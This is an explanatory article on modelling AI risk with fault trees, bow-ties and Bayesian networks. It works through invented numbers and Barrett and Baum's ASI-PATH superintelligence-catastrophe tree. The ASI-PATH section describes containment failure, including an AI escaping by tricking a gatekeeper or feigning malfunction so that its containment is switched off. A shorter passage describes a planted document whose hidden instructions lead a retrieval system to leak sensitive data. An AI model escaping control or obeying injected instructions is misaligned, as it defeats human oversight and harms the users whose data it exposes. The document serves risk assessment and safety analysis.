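# Causal Networks, Fault Trees and Bow-Tie Diagrams of AI Risk: Placing Racing, Policy and Security Upstream of Direct Failures

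## Proximate hazards, upstream conditions and the diagrams that connect them

A causal model of AI risk is a diagram that connects an unwanted outcome, such as a crippling cyberattack or the loss of human control over an AI system, with the events and circumstances that could cause it. Safety engineers have drawn such diagrams for nuclear reactors and other dangerous machinery for half a century, and a few researchers have drawn them for AI since about 2016. The diagrams include both failures that lead directly to the harm and circumstances that contribute less directly, such as a race between companies, a weak law or a badly guarded data centre. An analyst who assigns probabilities to these causes can calculate how likely the outcome is and how much removing one cause would change that likelihood.

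*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides risk modeling into scenario building (laying out the steps from a source of danger to a harm) and risk estimation (judging how likely and how severe each scenario is). They want analysts to do both together. Analysts need a scenario to estimate its probability, and scenarios are little help in choosing between precautions without those estimates.

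In a simple example, a company is about to finish a new AI system. Its rivals are close behind, so its managers cut safety testing from three months to three weeks. The system has a dangerous flaw that the skipped tests would have found. The company releases the system, fails to withdraw it in time, and people are harmed.

The release of the unsafe system is the proximate hazard, because few further causes lie between it and the harm. A hazard can also be something other than an event, and in the glossary of *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) it is often a capability, property or tendency of a model. The competitive pressure is an upstream condition. It does no harm by itself, and a company under pressure may still release a sound product, but it makes the failures more likely. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) identify competition that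 leads companies to cut corners on safety as a potentially important source of catastrophic risk. Testing and the monitoring after release that could have prompted a withdrawal are safeguards. The three-week test is a weakened safeguard, through which the pressure leads to the hazard.

### The same case in five diagrams

An analyst who wants to know how the harm could happen will probably start with a fault tree. The analyst puts the unwanted outcome, or top event, at the top of the page and works backwards, asking at each step what would have to go wrong to cause the event above. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), a manual for the US nuclear regulator, treats all the gates that link these events as versions of two basic types, AND and OR. The upper event requires all the lower events under an AND gate, but only one of them under an OR gate.

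In the example, people come to harm if the company releases an unsafe system AND fails to withdraw it in time. It releases an unsafe system if the system has a dangerous flaw AND the flaw gets past testing. The flaw gets past testing if the tests are too short to reveal it OR a manager overrides a failed test. The tree therefore has four basic events, and two combinations suffice for harm: a flaw, short tests and no timely withdrawal; or a flaw, an override and no timely withdrawal. Engineers call these minimal cut sets because, if any event is removed from one, the remaining events no longer suffice for harm. The flaw and the failed withdrawal appear in both sets, so preventing either would block every path to harm in this tree.

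Now for some invented numbers. Let the chance of a flaw be 0.2, of tests too short to bring it out 0.3, of an override 0.1, and of no timely withdrawal 0.4. Two rules carry these figures up the tree:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B)$$

$$P(A \text{ or } B) = 1 - (1 - P(A)) \times (1 - P(B))$$

The probability at an OR gate is one minus the probability that neither event happens. The flaw therefore gets past testing with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.37. An unsafe release has probability 0.2 × 0.37 = 0.074, and harm has probability 0.074 × 0.4, or about 3 per cent. Adding 0.3 and 0.1 instead would give 0.40, which is slightly too high because it double-counts the cases where both events happen. Vesely and colleagues accept that shortcut for rare events, where the error is small and on the cautious side.

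Both rules hold only if the events are independent, meaning that one happening does not change the chance of the other. Otherwise the AND rule becomes P(A) × P(B given A).

This tree leaves out competitive pressure, and it is hard to see where to add it. Pressure doesn't fit as an input to an OR gate, because it isn't enough on its own to cause the event above, or to an AND gate, because the event can happen without it. The handbook also has an INHIBIT gate, which lets a cause through only under a stated condition, but such a condition is either met or not, whereas pressure makes the event more likely by degrees.

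An event tree runs forwards from a first event, here the release of the unsafe system, to its possible outcomes. Suppose monitoring detects the flaw with probability 0.75 and, if it does, the company withdraws the system before anyone gets hurt with probability 0.8. The tree then has three ends: a timely withdrawal (0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60), a withdrawal that comes too late (0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15), and an undetected flaw (0.25). Only one of these can happen, so the probabilities of the two bad ends add up to 0.40, the figure assumed in the fault tree. Analysts often combine the methods by laying out the sequence after a first event as an event tree and using a fault tree for each safeguard in it that might fail.

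A bow-tie diagram is handier for someone who mainly wants to see which safeguards exist and where they are weak. The critical event, here the release of the unsafe system, sits in the middle. Lines run into it from the causes on the left and out of it to the consequences on the right, and the safeguards, called barriers, sit on these lines. Testing is a preventive barrier on the left, while monitoring and withdrawal are barriers on the right that limit the damage. Touzet and colleagues sketch a bow-tie around humans losing effective control over a powerful AI agent. Its barriers include interpretability tools and limits on computing power on the left, and internationally coordinated shutdown protocols on the right. Competitive pressure fits more easily into a bow-tie than into the fault tree. *Current State of Bow Tie Risk Assessment Method* (McGrath, Manton and colleagues, 2017) includes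 "degradation pathways" among the parts of a bow-tie, and pressure that weakens testing is one such pathway.

A Bayesian network gives the pressure a box of its own. Pearl (1985), in *Bayesian Networks*, defines such a network as a set of variables with arrows between them that never form a loop. The arrows stand for direct causal influence, and conditional probabilities give its strength. The variables with arrows into a given variable are its parents. In the example, arrows run from pressure to testing and from testing to the release. A second arrow runs from pressure to withdrawal, since a company in a hurry may also understaff its monitoring and hesitate to pull a product. Release and withdrawal are the parents of harm. Each variable then needs a conditional probability table, which gives its probabilities for every combination of its parents' states. For this network the tables fit into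 one:

| Variable | Parents | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Strong competitive pressure | none | 0.5 |
| Testing cut short | pressure | 0.8 if strong, 0.1 if weak |
| Unsafe release | testing | 0.14 if cut short, 0.02 if full |
| No timely withdrawal | pressure | 0.6 if strong, 0.2 if weak |
| Harm | release, withdrawal | 1 if both fail, otherwise 0 |

The rule of calculation is that the probability of any complete state of affairs is the product of each variable's probability given its parents:

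$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_i P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i)$$

The chance of strong pressure, short testing, an unsafe release, no timely withdrawal and harm all occurring together is therefore 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.14 × 0.6 × 1, or 3.4 per cent. Five yes-or-no variables have 32 combinations, so without the arrows an analyst would have to supply 31 numbers. With them, the analyst needs only 11, four of which are the three zeros and a single 1 in the last row.

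Adding up every combination that ends in harm gives 3.8 per cent, against 3.0 per cent in the fault tree. The chances of an unsafe release (0.074) and of no timely withdrawal (0.4), averaged over strong and weak pressure, are the same as in the fault tree. The difference comes entirely from the pressure, a common cause that makes both failures likely in the same companies at the same time, which multiplying the two averages does not account for. The network can also be used to infer causes from outcomes. Once harm has occurred, the probability that the company was under strong pressure rises from 50 to 92 per cent.

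An influence diagram is used to choose what to do. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, describe it as a Bayesian network with added decision nodes, which are variables whose values somebody chooses. The variables that the model treats as random are called chance nodes. If a regulator sets the length of testing, testing becomes a decision node, and the arrow from pressure to testing disappears because the company's hurry no longer determines how long the tests last. If the regulator requires full testing, the chance of harm is 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.8 per cent, compared with 3.8 per cent when the company decides.

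Pearl (2011), in a later encyclopedia entry also called *Bayesian Networks*, uses a garden sprinkler to explain why removing the arrow matters. Someone who sees the sprinkler running can infer that the season is probably dry, but someone who turns it on learns nothing about the season. Similarly, an outsider who sees a company cutting its tests short has evidence of strong pressure, and therefore of slow withdrawal, and should put the chance of harm at 7.8 per cent. If tests were short by order, whatever the pressure, the chance would be 5.6 per cent. An analyst who confuses seeing short tests with ordering them will misjudge what a change of policy can achieve.

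### From reactors to AI

The tree methods came out of American military and space engineering in the 1960s and early 1970s. One early analysis of the Minuteman missile needed only three fault trees, one of them for an inadvertent launch. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) made the methods famous. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, directed about 60 people over three years. About 50 commercial reactors were running, and none had had an accident with a significant release of radioactivity, so the risk "had to be estimated, rather than measured", a difficulty AI analysts will recognise. The team used event trees to define thousands of possible accident paths, and fault trees to estimate how likely each safety system was to fail, from data on pumps, valves and operator errors. They put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.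 According to the Commission's own history of the study, it later disavowed the executive summary under heavy criticism. The method remained in use, however, and a review group recommended using it more widely before the 1981 handbook appeared.

The origin of the bow-tie is less clear. According to *Bow-tie analysis* (2019), a methods sheet from Hamburg University of Technology (TUHH), the first bow-ties seem to date from a chemical-industry course in Australia in 1979, and the oil company Shell adopted the method in the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha platform disaster of 1988. Bayesian networks came from outside industrial safety. They began in the late 1970s as a model of how readers combine what they expect with what is on the page, and Pearl developed them during the 1980s into a general way of reasoning under uncertainty. Engineers and doctors have since adopted them for tasks including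 fault detection and medical diagnosis.

Barrett and Baum applied fault trees and influence diagrams to AI catastrophe in 2016 with a model called ASI-PATH, and the *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) mapped the main disagreements about advanced AI in software that accepts probabilities. Much of the quantitative work is recent. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) adapts risk assessment methods from nuclear reactors to AI systems. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) represents each of its attack scenarios as a Bayesian network, and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using such networks to turn vague limits on acceptable risk into numbers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which followed a workshop with 22 experts, reported no consensus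 on which type of diagram suits which class of AI risk.

### Why the background belongs in the picture

AI developers already test their systems extensively, but a diagram that includes racing and policy can help show what those tests leave out. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, for instance whether it can find and exploit a weakness in a piece of software, but not how likely anyone is to come to harm. That likelihood also depends on who gets hold of the model, what they want, how well their targets defend themselves, and what the developer does when something goes wrong. Touzet and colleagues point out that a capability score is an input to a risk model, and that many published assessments treat it as the output. Jackson and colleagues add that an assessment that leaves out how these factors interact can make a system look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

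In the small network above, two companies with the same system have the same one-in-five chance of a dangerous flaw and the same capability scores, but the chance of harm is 7.0 per cent under strong pressure and 0.6 per cent under weak pressure. No test of the system itself would reveal this elevenfold difference, because all of it comes from how the companies test and how they respond. The numbers are made up, and real pressure may matter far less or far more than this. Assessing only the system would not show how much it matters.

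Governments can seldom repair a flaw inside a model, but they can change how long companies must test, what they must report and how well they must guard their systems. A diagram has to include these requirements to help anyone choose among them.

Koessler and Schuett doubt that fault trees and event trees are enough for this on their own. Catastrophes from AI would involve interacting economic and political forces as well as component failures. Koessler and Schuett suspect that plain trees are too simple to give much insight into these interactions, though variations on them might. They seem to be right about plain trees, and the difficulty of placing competitive pressure in the fault tree was a small example. Bayesian networks handle the interactions better, but each condition an analyst adds may be correlated with all the others. Jackson and colleagues count ten pairs of parameters in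 a model with five parameters and forty-five in a model with ten. Most current models deal with this problem by assuming that the parameters are independent.

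## Choosing the top event and where hazard ends and condition begins

In the example of the hurried company, the top event was "harm", which is too vague for a real model. An analyst has to decide what kind of harm counts, how bad it must be, over what period, and whose AI systems could cause it. These choices can change the result more than any later work on the probabilities.

The small Bayesian network gave a 3.8 per cent chance of harm from one release by one company. If the top event is harm from at least one of ten such companies, the chance is 32 per cent when the companies are independent, and 29 per cent when all ten face the same pressure, whether strong or weak. A stricter standard of severity lowers the chance. California's AI law SB 53, as Jackson and colleagues summarise it, ties catastrophic risk to events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. If one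 harmful release in a hundred is that bad, the chance for a single release drops to about 0.04 per cent.

The period matters in the same way, so *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* has assessors set a time frame at the start and state every likelihood for it. Jackson and colleagues prefer to assess the whole AI system, including its tools and interfaces, rather than the model alone. A model that only answers questions may be harmless, but the same model can do harm if it has access to a bank's computers.

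### Three top events compared

Barrett and Baum place the top event of ASI-PATH at the end of the causal chain. An AI improves itself until it far surpasses humans, gains a "decisive strategic advantage" (enough power to dominate the world) and uses it to cause a major global catastrophe. They deliberately leave open how bad the catastrophe has to be, because that depends on moral questions such as the value of distant generations. They assume that an AI able to dominate humanity is not a catastrophe merely because it exists, even though humanity has then lost control of its own destiny. They call this assumption contestable and use it only as a starting point. Because of it, the diagram requires one more condition for catastrophe after the AI gains this power, which is that nothing deters the AI from acting on its unsafe goals.

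The *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* stops a step earlier, at "points of no return", which are states from which an existential catastrophe is very likely. It does not model the catastrophe itself, because that could unfold in too many ways. One point of no return is reached when a project with catastrophic aims gains a decisive advantage. The model assumes that disaster follows, so it leaves out deterrence. A "project" includes the people who direct the AI, so an obedient system with malicious owners also counts. MTAIR also covers a gradual loss of control, in which many AI systems gain influence but none ever dominates. ASI-PATH does not include that route.

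Cyber models made with *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* have a much more modest top event, the economic damage from attacks in a year, in US dollars. The result might be a probability that the damage exceeds some amount. The great advantage of this top event is that people can compare predictions with what happens. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures stay flat, the modellers have reason to review it. The comparison is rough because damage estimates vary widely between sources, as participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop pointed out. A dollar figure also omits any harm that nobody has priced, and SaferAI, the organisation behind the method, does not claim that it works for diffuse harms such as disruption of the labour market.

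With a late top event like ASI-PATH's, the analyst must estimate steps that nobody has observed. An early one is easier to estimate but may occur without terrible consequences. For loss of control, MTAIR's compromise seems the best of the three, although the model omits the possibility that people recover from a temporary loss of control, which an analyst who uses it should probably add.

### A test for upstream conditions

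The choice of top event also determines which causes are proximate and which are upstream, so these terms describe a cause's position in a particular model. In the example the release was the proximate hazard, but if a regulator takes the release as the top event, the short tests become proximate. Racing between states is an upstream condition in a model of accidents, but in a model of war over AI it could be the last step before the fighting starts.

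Within one model, there is a usable test. A factor is purely upstream of a hazard if, once the hazard and the states of the safeguards are fixed, it tells us nothing more about the harm. With *H* for the hazard, *S* for the safeguards and *U* for the factor:

$$P(\text{harm} \mid H, S, U) = P(\text{harm} \mid H, S)$$

The equation has to hold for every combination of states that can occur. If it does, statisticians say the hazard and the safeguards "screen off" the factor from the harm.

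In the small network, competitive pressure still affects the chance of harm after an unsafe release, because it also affects whether the company withdraws the system in time. The chance of harm is 60 per cent under strong pressure and 20 per cent under weak pressure. Once we also know whether the company withdrew the system in time, pressure makes no difference to the chance of harm, so it passes this test for an upstream condition. An irrelevant factor such as the price of coffee would pass too, so an upstream condition must also change the chance of the hazard or of a safeguard failing.

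The analyst has to apply the test before drawing the arrows, using what people know about the world. A finished network can't be used for this, because leaving out an arrow from pressure to harm already assumes that pressure passes the test. If a factor fails, either it needs its own arrow to the harm or the model is missing a variable between the two.

Suppose we change the top event from "harm" to "more than 50 deaths". After an unsafe release and a failed withdrawal, let its chance be 10 per cent under strong pressure and 4 per cent under weak pressure, because hurried companies launch to more users at once. Racing now fails the test, but we can fix this by adding the size of the launch as a variable. Let the chance of the top event be 12 per cent after a wide launch and 2 per cent after a narrow one, and let 80 per cent of launches be wide under strong pressure but only 20 per cent under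 weak pressure. These figures give the same 10 and 4 per cent, and once we know the size of the launch, knowing the pressure again doesn't change the chance of the top event. Racing was purely upstream of "harm", but it is purely upstream of "more than 50 deaths" only when the model includes the size of the launch.

Anyone who steals a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, can run a copy of it. If the thief is a rival company, the developer's lead shrinks and the pressure to hurry grows, so the theft acts as an upstream condition. If criminals use the copy for attacks, the theft is a hazard. A hostile state might use one copy both to compete and to attack. Suppose a thief has a 20 per cent chance of causing harm. Even if the developer's own release is safe, theft then raises the chance of harm from zero to 20 per cent. Theft therefore fails the test for a purely upstream condition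 and needs an arrow to harm as well as one to pressure. Withdrawing the model doesn't help, because the developer can't recall a stolen copy. Poor security is purely upstream of the theft if it contributes to harm only by letting thieves in.

Weak regulation allows short tests, which puts it upstream of the release. It may also slow the emergency response by leaving the authorities without incident reports or the power to order a shutdown. Suppose that after an unsafe release and a failed withdrawal, the authorities fail to prevent harm in 50 per cent of cases under strong rules and 80 per cent under weak ones. Regulation then fails the test for an upstream condition, because it still changes the probability of harm after the release and the failed withdrawal. It passes once the analyst adds the emergency response as a separate safeguard. Regulation is then a common cause, with arrows to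 both testing and response, as pressure was for testing and withdrawal. A purely upstream condition can therefore do much of its damage after the hazard has occurred.

### Rival uses of "hazard"

Writers on AI risk disagree about which part of the chain to call the hazard. In the cyber models, it is usually a capability. Jackson and colleagues call capabilities "risk sources" in one passage and hazards in another. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) defines a risk source as anything that, alone or in combination, can give rise to risk, and notes that some international standards use "hazard" for essentially the same idea. Its risk sources include inadequate safeguards. In the running example, the flaw, the short tests and the competitive pressure would all qualify, so the term is useful for a checklist but doesn't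 help in deciding where to put each of them in a diagram.

Other writers use "hazard" for something closer to an event. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* treats hazards and capabilities as related but distinct. Knowledge of coding is a capability of the system, while bypassing a security control is a hazard.

The probability assigned to a hazard depends on whether the hazard is a property or an event. A capability is a property that a developer can test for, and the developer may be 90 per cent sure that a model has it. An attack using that capability is an event with a frequency, and the chance that someone carries one out successfully this year may be 1 per cent. Two analysts could agree completely and still report these different figures as "the probability of the hazard". Labelling each hazard in a diagram as a property or an event would help avoid this confusion.

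### From a system's properties to society

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* offers a systematic way to look for hazards in the first place. It sorts the "aspects" of an AI system into four categories:

- Capabilities are what the system can do, such as planning or reasoning.
- Domain knowledge is what it knows about risky subjects, such as biochemistry or computer security.
- Affordances are the inputs, settings and surroundings that let it act, such as unrestricted internet access.
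- Impact domains are where the effects land, on individuals, society or the biosphere.

Pathways to harm start from capabilities, knowledge or affordances and end in an impact domain. Each has one hazard close to its source and another close to the harm, with steps between them. In one example, a system can add outside documents to the store of information it consults. The hazard near the source is an attacker adding a document with hidden instructions. The system absorbs the document, retrieves it later while answering a routine query, and forwards sensitive data to an outsider. That transfer is the hazard near the harm, a breach of privacy. An analyst who wants the proximate hazard should choose the transfer, but a developer deciding which documents to let in will care more about the planted document.

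The framework uses "propagation operators" to describe how a risk spreads, grows or changes between steps. One example starts with a diagnostic system that is slightly biased against a group of patients. Small harms add up as doctors use it (accrual), other hospitals adopt similar models with the same bias (correlation), and medical practice adapts until it relies on them (entrainment), by which point a minor error in one product has become a public health problem. Assessors can also apply an operator to an existing pathway to see whether it suggests a new one. They may estimate an operator's effect with a validated model, but for societal steps they more often rely on structured expert judgement.

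Racing between developers doesn't clearly fit any of the starting points, because it isn't a property of an AI system. Background conditions are easier to include through the impact domains. Assessors raise each aspect to its highest plausible level while holding the others fixed. When they do this for an impact domain, they can find that an AI system endangers a society with weaker institutions even though the system has not improved. The scheme is therefore better at finding hazards than at explaining why a company allowed them.

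### How far back to go

Every condition has its own causes. Competitive pressure may come from investors, who may be reacting to interest rates, and an analyst could keep tracing the chain back indefinitely.

The screening-off test helps the analyst decide how far back to trace causes. If investors' expectations matter only because they increase competitive pressure, the probability of strong pressure already includes their effect, and the analyst can leave them out. An earlier cause is still worth including if it affects several parts of the model or if someone who will use the model can change it. Rivalry between states, for example, might both increase the pressure on companies and lead spies to steal weights, and leaving it out would make those two dangers look independent. A finance ministry might want the diagram to include investors' expectations because it may be able to influence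 them.

Evidence also limits how much detail a model should include. In the method behind the cyber models, analysts split a step until an expert could estimate each part. They stop when choosing particular sub-steps would introduce more error than asking for one overall figure, typically where records show how often a step succeeds but not how. The same reasoning applies to tracing causes further back. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop doubted that the available data justify much more complexity, and adding detail without data can make estimates seem better supported than they are.

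If the boundary is too narrow, the model omits routes to harm. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the weights are stolen, independently of everything else in the small network, and that a thief again causes harm with probability 0.2. This route has a 2 per cent chance of leading to harm, and including it raises the total from 3.8 to 5.7 per cent. An analyst who considers only the developer's own release will miss a third of the risk. Real models leave out far more. The cyber method's lists of attackers, targets and types of attack give 560 combinations, but its makers model only a small selection. Jackson and colleagues conclude that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds. Lower bounds can still help in comparing precautions, but they are a poor basis for declaring a system safe.

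Barrett and Baum guard against omissions with catch-all branches, such as "other seed AI" for unforeseen kinds of self-improving system. These branches are useful reminders, but someone still has to estimate their probabilities. None of them covers a catastrophe without self-improvement, because the chosen scenario excludes it.

Counting the same factor twice is harder to spot. Suppose an expert thinks of a company under strong pressure and puts the chance of an unsafe release at 11.6 per cent, which is correct for such a company in the small network. The analyst mistakes this figure for the average over all companies and scales it up for racing, by the ratio of 11.6 to the true average of 7.4. The chance of an unsafe release becomes 18.2 per cent, and the chance of harm under strong pressure becomes 10.9 per cent instead of 7.0. The analyst could have avoided this by telling the expert which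 conditions to hold fixed. As a similar precaution, the cyber models leave out any step that could fail only in ways an earlier step already covers.

Overlap is less of a problem while an analyst is still searching for hazards. The categories in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* overlap on purpose, so that a danger missed under one heading may turn up under another. Adding up the results would count some dangers twice. The framework instead reports the highest risk level among the scenarios for each group of aspects. This avoids double counting, but it also gives a group with ten separate moderate dangers the same rating as a group with one.

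## Working backwards from catastrophe with a fault tree

NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) likens the backward reasoning of a fault tree to the work of Sherlock Holmes, who reconstructs the events that led to a crime. It also says that failure is more practical to model than success because people agree more easily on what counts as failure. If a new aircraft flies fast but carries less than its designers hoped, they may argue about whether it is a success, but nobody will argue about a crash. Similarly, people disagree about what a good future with superintelligent AI would look like, but few would dispute that human extinction is a failure.

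Barrett and Baum's ASI-PATH model is a useful fault tree to learn from. It is large enough to raise most of the method's difficulties, and Barrett and Baum marked two gates they did not know how to draw.

### Six conditions for a catastrophe

Barrett and Baum call the self-improving AI that humans first build a "seed AI". They call its improvement into a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than humans, the "takeoff". The AND gate directly below the top event, a global catastrophe, has two branches: the AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, and it acts unsafely. Each branch has its own AND gate with three conditions.

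| Branch | Condition | Why it might not hold |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive advantage | Takeoff to superintelligence is possible | Self-improvement may run out before that level, or humans may be unable to start it |
| Decisive advantage | Humans create a seed AI | No project succeeds, or someone stops the projects that would |
| Decisive advantage | Containment fails | Limits on the AI's growth or reach hold |
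| Unsafe action | Human attempts to make its goals safe fail | The designers succeed |
| Unsafe action | The AI does not make its own goals safe | A very intelligent AI might become cooperative without human help |
| Unsafe action | Nothing deters the AI | Another agent convinces it that a catastrophe is against its interests |

The catastrophe requires all six conditions, so preventing any one of them prevents it. Their probabilities multiply, so even if each condition is fairly likely, the catastrophe is much less likely. If each condition has an 80 per cent chance of holding once the earlier ones do, the chance of catastrophe is 26 per cent. At 50 per cent each, it is below 2 per cent.

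Sotala (2018) argues in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* that many different chains of events could lead to catastrophe, though he accepts the common objection that any specific takeover story is unlikely. If three independent routes each had a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one would be 27 per cent. A low result from ASI-PATH would therefore offer little reassurance about routes other than takeoff from a seed AI.

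Unlike the other five conditions, whether takeoff is possible is already settled, and no policy can change it. We assign it a probability only because we don't know the answer. If takeoff is impossible, it is impossible for every project, so an analyst who extends the tree to ten projects should not treat this condition as ten independent events.

### Minimal cut sets for a failure of containment

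Barrett and Baum use "containment" for any measure that keeps an AI from gaining a decisive advantage. The condition "containment fails" has two nodes below it. One is the failure of takeoff limits, which are meant to stop the AI from becoming superintelligent. The other is the failure of superintelligence containment, which is meant to restrain an AI that is already superintelligent.

Takeoff limits can fail in six ways. The AI may improve itself by getting more hardware, faster hardware or better software, and each of these can happen in a "hard" takeoff, too fast for people to intervene, or in a slower "soft" one. Superintelligence containment can fail because the developers use none or because the AI escapes, perhaps by tricking a gatekeeper or by pretending to malfunction so that someone switches the containment off.

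The paper is inconsistent about the gate that joins these two nodes. Barrett and Baum first write that containment fails if takeoff limits fail *or* superintelligence containment fails. They then restate this as the AI taking off *and* the superintelligence not being contained. Their definition of containment supports AND, since either kind of measure is enough to stop the AI from dominating the world. If each kind fails independently with probability 0.5, the probability that containment fails is 0.25 with an AND gate and 0.75 with an OR gate.

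The choice of gate changes the minimal cut sets. With an AND gate, each set pairs one of the six takeoff routes with one of the two containment failures, for instance rapid software improvement with developers who use no containment. There are 6 × 2 = 12 such sets, and blocking both containment failures would make all six takeoff routes harmless. With an OR gate, there are eight sets of one event each, so every event is a single point of failure.

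The other conditions multiply the number of sets. The tree has seven ways to create a seed AI. Six are single events. The seventh, whole brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain on a computer), needs three steps: scanning a brain, translating the scan into a digital model and simulating it. With the AND version of containment, the branch for decisive advantage therefore has 7 × 12 = 84 minimal cut sets, all of which include "takeoff is possible".

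Multiplying probabilities along these sets requires care because some events are not independent. For example, a single takeoff cannot be both hard and soft. If a hard takeoff has probability 0.2 and a soft one 0.3, the chance of either is 0.5, but the OR rule for independent events would give 0.44.

Takeoff speed also affects the other branch. Barrett and Baum point out that one proposal for making an AI's goals safe, training it with rewards and punishments as it improves, is possible only in a soft takeoff. In a hypothetical case, hard and soft takeoffs are equally likely. Containment fails with probability 0.9 in a hard takeoff and 0.3 in a soft one, and attempts at safe goals fail with probability 0.9 and 0.5. Multiplying the averages, 0.6 and 0.7, gives 0.42 for both failures together. The correct figure is 0.48, because takeoff speed is a common cause of both failures, as competitive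 pressure was in the small network.

### Where institutions enter the tree

Human institutions appear in ASI-PATH mostly as decision nodes, with arrows to the events that they could make less likely. Barrett and Baum include five interventions:

- Review boards could stop or redirect risky projects. They affect the creation of each type of seed AI, and whether developers use containment at all.
- Enhancing human abilities, for instance with brain-computer interfaces, might let people keep up with a soft takeoff.
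- Confinement, meaning restrictions built into the AI, makes escape less likely.
- Enforcement, in which other AIs hold the dangerous one back, also makes escape less likely.
- Encouraging safety research reduces the ways in which attempts at safe goals can fail.

Safety research alone has 30 arrows. The tree includes three ways of trying to give an AI safe goals: mathematical proof before launch, training during takeoff, and any other method. Each can fail for five reasons (nobody tries, the theory is wrong, the implementation is faulty, an adversary interferes, or something else happens), and each reason can apply before or during takeoff. Barrett and Baum draw separate arrows because the effect may differ from node to node. For example, funding might easily lead developers to attempt a proof before launch, but it could hardly produce a new theory during takeoff.

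These details make the tree very large. If all three kinds of attempt must fail, there are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations of failures. Pairing each combination with each of the 84 sets from the other branch gives 84,000 minimal cut sets. NASA reports that a risk assessment of the Space Shuttle could also contain tens of thousands of accident sequences, but engineers could test many of the Shuttle's parts.

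The fault tree mostly leaves out the circumstances that determine whether an intervention works. Barrett and Baum write that a review board might misjudge a project, overlook a secret one or have no power over one abroad, where an international treaty could help. The tree has a box for review boards but none for secrecy or the treaty.

The paper barely covers competition. It mentions that developers in a race might prefer to launch without waiting for a proof, and that a competing team might be the adversary who interferes with an AI's goals. A companion chapter, *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development* (Barrett and Baum, 2017), lists an arms race among the potentially important factors, but its fault tree has no node for one either. The chapter describes the whole problem as a different kind of race, in which society must develop safety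 measures before superintelligence.

A fault tree handles such a race badly because its gates don't represent time. Suppose the safety measures are equally likely to become ready at any moment in the next 20 years. If superintelligence arrives after 15 years, there is a 25 per cent chance that they come too late. If competition brings the date forward to year 10, the chance is 50 per cent. In ASI-PATH an analyst could record this only by raising the probability that human attempts at safe goals fail, and the tree would not show why it had gone up.

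Competition might even lower the probability of another condition. Barrett and Baum note that building a seed AI earlier leaves less time for safety work, but the AI may take off more slowly on weaker hardware, which would make it easier to contain. Whether haste makes catastrophe more likely depends on which effect is larger, so an analyst needs to model how racing affects both conditions.

Competition can also cause containment to fail without the AI escaping. Sotala lists economic or competitive pressure among the reasons developers might release an AI voluntarily. He also describes a company whose AI only gives advice, but whose managers no longer dare to ignore it because it has never been wrong. An analyst using ASI-PATH might count this AI as contained, even though it effectively makes the company's decisions.

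### When nobody knows which gate to draw

Barrett and Baum draw a second version of the safe-goals branch, built around particular safety measures. Developers can try four kinds before takeoff: giving the AI goals that will be safe afterwards, keeping its goals stable, making it open to training during takeoff, and other measures. It is unclear how many of these have to work, so Barrett and Baum label the gate "AND/OR?". An AI that is open to training may not need safe goals at the start, because people can correct them later, so one working measure might be enough. But safe goals are of little use if they change during takeoff, which suggests that developers need several measures at once.

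They assign no probabilities, but some invented ones show how much the gate matters. Let each measure fail with probability 0.5, independently of the others. If any one working measure is enough, the branch fails only when all four fail, which is an AND gate. If all four are needed, it fails when at least one does, which is an OR gate:

$$P(\text{all four fail}) = 0.5^4 = 0.0625$$

$$P(\text{at least one fails}) = 1 - 0.5^4 = 0.9375$$

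The choice of gate changes the result fifteenfold. If experts disagree about whether each measure fails with probability 0.4 or 0.6, the AND gate gives between 0.03 and 0.13, and the OR gate between 0.87 and 0.97. Their disagreement changes the result by about 0.1, while the choice of gate changes it by more than 0.7 with either estimate. In this example, choosing the correct gate therefore matters more than refining the 0.5.

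A second "AND/OR?" gate sits above this one. Developers can also take safety measures during takeoff, and these may either make up for earlier failures or be needed in addition to the earlier measures. If they too fail with probability 0.5, there are four possible results:

| Measures before takeoff | Measures during takeoff | Chance that attempts at safe goals fail |
|---|---|---|
| One of the four is enough | Can make up for earlier failures | 0.03 |
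| One of the four is enough | Also needed | 0.53 |
| All four needed | Can make up for earlier failures | 0.47 |
| All four needed | Also needed | 0.97 |

Barrett and Baum suggest that an analyst could give each combination of gates a probability. If all the combinations are equally likely, the average here is exactly 0.5. That figure may be useful for a bet, but on its own it is a poor guide to research because it doesn't show how much people could learn by finding out which row is true. It would be better to report all four rows along with the average.

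The true arrangement may well combine the two simple gates. Barrett and Baum's examples suggest that safe goals and stable goals are needed together, while openness to training could replace both. If the "other measures" could also replace both, the measures before takeoff would fail with probability 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.19, far from the result of either gate alone.

These results also depend on whether the measures fail independently. Suppose half of all projects are rushed, and each measure fails with probability 0.8 in a rushed project and 0.2 in a careful one, so the average is still 0.5. The AND gate now gives 0.21 instead of 0.06, because a rushed project often loses all four measures together, and the OR gate gives 0.79 instead of 0.94. Redundant safeguards therefore provide much less protection when one upstream condition can weaken them all.

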